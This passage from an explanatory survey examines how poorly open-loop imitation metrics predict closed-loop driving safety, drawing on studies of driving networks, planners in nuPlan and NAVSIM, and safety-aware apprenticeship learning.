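Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car from camera images, varying the training data, the network and the training method. At several stages of training, they measured each network's squared steering error on recordings of an expert program, then had it attempt 25 trips. In a town the networks had never seen, the correlation between error and the share of trips completed was only 0.39 for the half with the smallest errors. (This leaves out the minus sign, since smaller errors should go with more completed trips.)

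Two of the networks had the same squared error in the new town, 0.0066, but one completed 4% of its trips and the other 56%. In another pair with similar errors, one network drove well and the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A turn takes so few steps that getting it wrong hardly changes the average error.

The correlation depended heavily on which states the test covered. It rose to 0.54 with recordings in which random noise had pushed the expert off course, and to 0.77 with images from side cameras pointing 30 degrees left and right. A side camera's view resembles what the car would see after veering off, so the test includes some states that a straying agent would reach.

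A different error formula helped too. Absolute error gave a correlation of 0.61, and checking only whether the network chose correctly between left, straight and right gave 0.65. Codevilla and colleagues also tried adding up errors over successive steps, because errors in the same direction accumulate. If a car's heading is off by one degree at every metre, alternately left and right, the car stays within 2 cm of its route. If the error is always to the left, the car is 1.7 metres off after 100 metres, although the average error is the same. Surprisingly, adding up the errors didn't improve the correlation.

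The networks only steered, while the expert program controlled the speed, so the test could not detect a network that fails to brake. The test also measured completed trips rather than harm, though networks that completed more trips tended to drive further between infractions such as collisions ($r = 0.77$).

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison with 82 models on longer routes with heavier traffic. Their main outcome was the *driving score*, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. The left-straight-right measure, the best in 2018, reached only 0.22. Aich and colleagues suspect it did well earlier because the roads were so simple.

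They got a better result by giving more weight to errors at moments when the model was uncertain:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} u_i^{\,k}\,\ell(\hat a_i, a_i).$$

Here $\ell$ is the error between the model's action $\hat a_i$ and the expert's action $a_i$, and $k$ sets how much the uncertainty $u_i$ matters. To estimate $u_i$, they switched off random parts of the network several times and measured how much its output varied. A weighted sum of such averages correlated with the driving score at 0.69, and at 0.80 when they estimated uncertainty from a group of networks instead. The weighted sum was also the best predictor of the other outcomes they checked, including collisions.

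Applying a single model's uncertainties to all 82 models worked about as well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.73 for two different choices of model. The weights therefore seem to mainly pick out difficult moments, whichever model is driving. But all 82 models were variants of one design, and Aich and colleagues tuned the formula, so it might do worse on other planners. On a small remote-controlled car, the weighted error was the best predictor in short staged tests, but an unweighted error predicted the driving score better on longer routes.

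### Distance from the human's route

Many driving programs are *planners*, which output a route for the next few seconds instead of a steering angle. nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, scores planners from 0 to 100 in both ways. Its open-loop score measures how closely a planned route follows the human's over eight seconds. Its closed-loop score combines collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort over 15 seconds of driving. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared the two on 1,118 scenes:

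| Planner | Closeness to the human's route | Driving, other cars repeat recorded movements | Driving, other cars react |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Hybrid (both) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| The human's own route | 100 | 94 | 80 |

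When the hybrid and the human are excluded, the planners closest to the human's route tended to drive worst. The rank correlation between closeness and driving quality was −0.77 in tests where the other cars were reactive. In one scene, IDM chose a different lane from the human and drove safely along it, while PDM-Open chose the human's lane but left the road as its small errors built up.

PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's closeness score can rise without any change in its driving. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan. PDM-Hybrid takes those two seconds from PDM-Closed and uses a learned model to bring the rest closer to what a human would do. It therefore drives just as PDM-Closed does, but its closeness score is twice as high. An early version won the 2023 nuPlan competition, which counted both closeness and driving scores.

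In the last row, the human's recorded route scores 94 among cars that repeat their recorded movements, but only 80 among cars that react. The score drops because a recording can't adjust to other cars as a living expert would, so a route that was safe in the original traffic may not be safe when those cars move differently.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), the paper on nuPlan, warns that the reactive cars follow rules similar to IDM's, which may favour IDM. That doesn't explain the reversal, because IDM also beat PDM-Open by 76 to 50 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements.

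Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven planners, some of them newer. Their figures give a rank correlation of −0.14 between distance from the recorded route and driving score, where a perfect predictor would give −1. (The paper prints −0.36, but with seven planners neither value is distinguishable from zero.)

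Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, looked at danger more directly. They showed annotators the human's route and a planner's route in 151 rare and difficult scenes, and asked whether the planner's departure from the human's route added danger. Poutine, the planner closest to the human (2.44 metres away on average over five seconds), added danger in 65% of scenes. RAP, the furthest of the three planners at 2.62 metres, did so in 51%. For collision danger alone, the figures were 17% and 9%.

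The result shows that the planner nearest the expert need not be the safest. It can't establish a trend, because it compares only three planners that differ by 18 centimetres. Danger was also judged from planned routes, not crashes, and the largest category was poor-quality driving, which may often be harmless.

One possible remedy is to compare each plan with several good routes. *WOD-E2E* (2025), the source of these scenes, uses three routes that people have rated from 0 to 10. A plan that stays close enough to one of them gets that route's rating, or the highest rating if it is close to several. Sun and colleagues still found added danger in 40% of the plans with the best scores, and they considered this score a worse guide to danger than plain distance. Three routes don't cover every safe way through a scene, and a small departure from a good route can still lead into another car.

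### Scoring what a plan leads to

*NAVSIM* (2024) drops the comparison with the human's route. The planner sees one recorded scene and plans four seconds of driving. A simple simulation then moves the car along the plan while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. Each part of the score lies between 0 and 1:

$$\text{no collision} \times \text{on the road} \times \frac{5\,(\text{time to collision}) + 5\,(\text{progress}) + 2\,(\text{comfort})}{12}.$$

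The score is zero if the car leaves the road or hits another road user. This resembles weighting each departure from the expert's policy by its harm, except that the simulation covers only four seconds and other road users don't react to the car. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) still classes the test as open-loop, because the planner gets no feedback.

In a test of 151 planners on 396 scenes, this score tracked closed-loop driving better than nuPlan's closeness score did, for each of five types of planner. Simulating more seconds of each plan strengthened the link. The choice of scenes also matters. Across all the recorded scenes, a planner that only kept its speed and direction scored 79, compared with 91 for human drivers. After the researchers removed the easy scenes and those with faulty labels, it scored 22 and the humans scored 95.

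Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage that tests the planner away from the human's route. For each scene, they generate images from about a dozen positions around the point the human reached after four seconds. The planner plans again from each position $x^i$ and gets a score $s_2^i$ there. These scores count for more the closer the position is to $\hat x$, the point where the planner's own first plan ended:

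$$s = s_1\sum_i \hat w^i s_2^i, \qquad \hat w^i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i - \hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $s_1$ is the score of the first plan. This approximates a test at the agent's own states with about a sixth as many planning steps as a full simulation. Over 83 planners, its correlation with closed-loop driving was 0.89, compared with 0.83 for a single stage and almost none for distance from the human's route.

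Cao and colleagues also measured how much harder it is to plan from states off the human's route. One learned planner scored 62.3 on real images and 61.0 on generated images of the same views, so image quality hardly mattered. It scored 44.2 from the shifted positions.

Some of the agreement behind the 0.89 is built in, because both scores come from nearly the same formula for collisions, progress and comfort. Aich and colleagues found that the single-stage score predicted driving less well in their own simulator than in nuPlan. Cao and colleagues don't claim that their score predicts how a real car would drive.

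Wang and colleagues compared the single-stage score with driving scores from a different simulator and found a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress part of the score but only 0.45 for the collision part. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight but the fifth-best driving score. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they also say that the driving score used in this comparison omits those penalties.

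The driving score is a poor measure of harm. Hitting another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6, so a car that hits one and finishes its route scores higher (0.6) than a car that stops safely halfway (0.5). A high correlation with this score therefore doesn't show that a test can identify the safest planner.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, report outcomes closer to harm. They ran planners in 433 scenes reconstructed from real drives and counted those in which the planner caused a collision or left the road:

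| Planner | Single-stage NAVSIM score | Closed-loop score | Scenes with a collision or road exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.35 | 142 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.33 | 124 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.19 | 196 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.77 | 60 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.91 | 30 |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.38 | 127 |

DrivoR has the best NAVSIM score but failed in about a third of the scenes. It also had the best two-stage score of the learned planners that Cao and colleagues list from March 2026. The rank correlation between the first two columns is −0.60, due in large part to py123d_garage and Lao Siji, which had trained in this simulator. Without them, the correlation is −0.20, based on only four planners. Those four were also driving with unfamiliar scenes and cameras, so their failures can't all be due to the difference between open and closed loop.

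Lao Siji began as openpilot, a driver-assistance program already in use on real roads. After training on human recordings, it scored zero in 91 of the 433 scenes. Further training on corrections for states it had reached itself, as in DAgger, reduced the number of zero-scoring scenes to 35.

### Planners of the same family

Closeness to an expert seems to predict safety better when the agents being compared are similar. Waymo's researchers trained models of one design with increasing amounts of computation (*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, 2025). Open-loop errors and closed-loop failures fell along similar curves, and the researchers suggest that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. Sun and colleagues likewise found that a plan's distance from the human's route was more closely related to its danger among plans from a single planner than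 across planners.

A likely reason is that a larger model of the same design makes the same kinds of mistakes less often, so the average harm per departure stays about the same and fewer departures mean less total harm. Two models of different designs may make the same number of mistakes but of very different kinds.

This is encouraging for an evaluator who follows one agent through training, since successive versions of an agent have a lot in common. But the networks that Codevilla and colleagues tested were also similar, some of them the same network at different stages of training, and the correlation was still only 0.39. Training can also remove the less harmful mistakes first. If an agent departs from the experts half as often but the average harm per departure triples, it does 50% more harm while appearing to improve.

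### Safe recordings, unsafe policy

The language model studies described earlier compared a smaller model with a larger one on the smaller model's own text, but they measured correct answers, not harm. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) did measure safety, in worlds simple enough for a program to calculate the probability of harm.

In their first example, an agent crosses a grid of 64 cells, some of them unsafe, and one move in five goes in a random direction. The agent learned from 10,000 recorded runs of an expert, none of which entered an unsafe cell. The resulting policy enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 82.6%.

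The expert wasn't safe either. Its policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, so 10,000 safe runs in a row would be practically impossible by chance. The recordings must have left out the expert's failures or stopped before they happened, so an evaluator who relied on them would have thought the expert was perfectly safe.

Zhou and Li don't report how close the learned policy was to the expert. Their method doesn't compare actions at all. It describes each cell by four features with values between 0 and 1, and compares the expected totals of those features over a run:

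$$\lVert \mu_\pi - \mu_e \rVert \leq 10, \qquad \mu_\pi = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t f(s_t)\Big],$$

where $f(s_t)$ lists the features of the cell at step $t$, $\mu_e$ is the expert's total and $\gamma$ is 0.99. This is a loose test of safety. If a policy replaces three steps of a safe route with three steps through unsafe cells, each total changes by at most 3 and the distance by at most 6. A policy could therefore cross unsafe cells in every run and still count as close to the expert.

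Their second example is better evidence that this can happen. An agent had to balance a pole on a cart, and a state was unsafe if the pole leaned too far while the cart was too far to the same side. All 2,000 recorded runs were safe. The learning algorithm stopped after two of a possible 50 rounds, presumably because it had found a policy within the permitted distance of the recorded runs. That policy had a 49.1% chance of reaching an unsafe state.

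To fix this, Zhou and Li state the safety requirement separately. After each round of learning, a program calculates the new policy's probability of reaching an unsafe state. If this is above the limit, the program produces examples of unsafe runs, and the agent learns to avoid them while staying close to the expert. In the grid, with a limit of 5%, the agent's risk fell to 4.2%, about a sixth of the expert's. On the cart, with a limit of 10%, the risk fell to 7.2%, but the agent kept the pole up for an average of 136 steps instead of 165.
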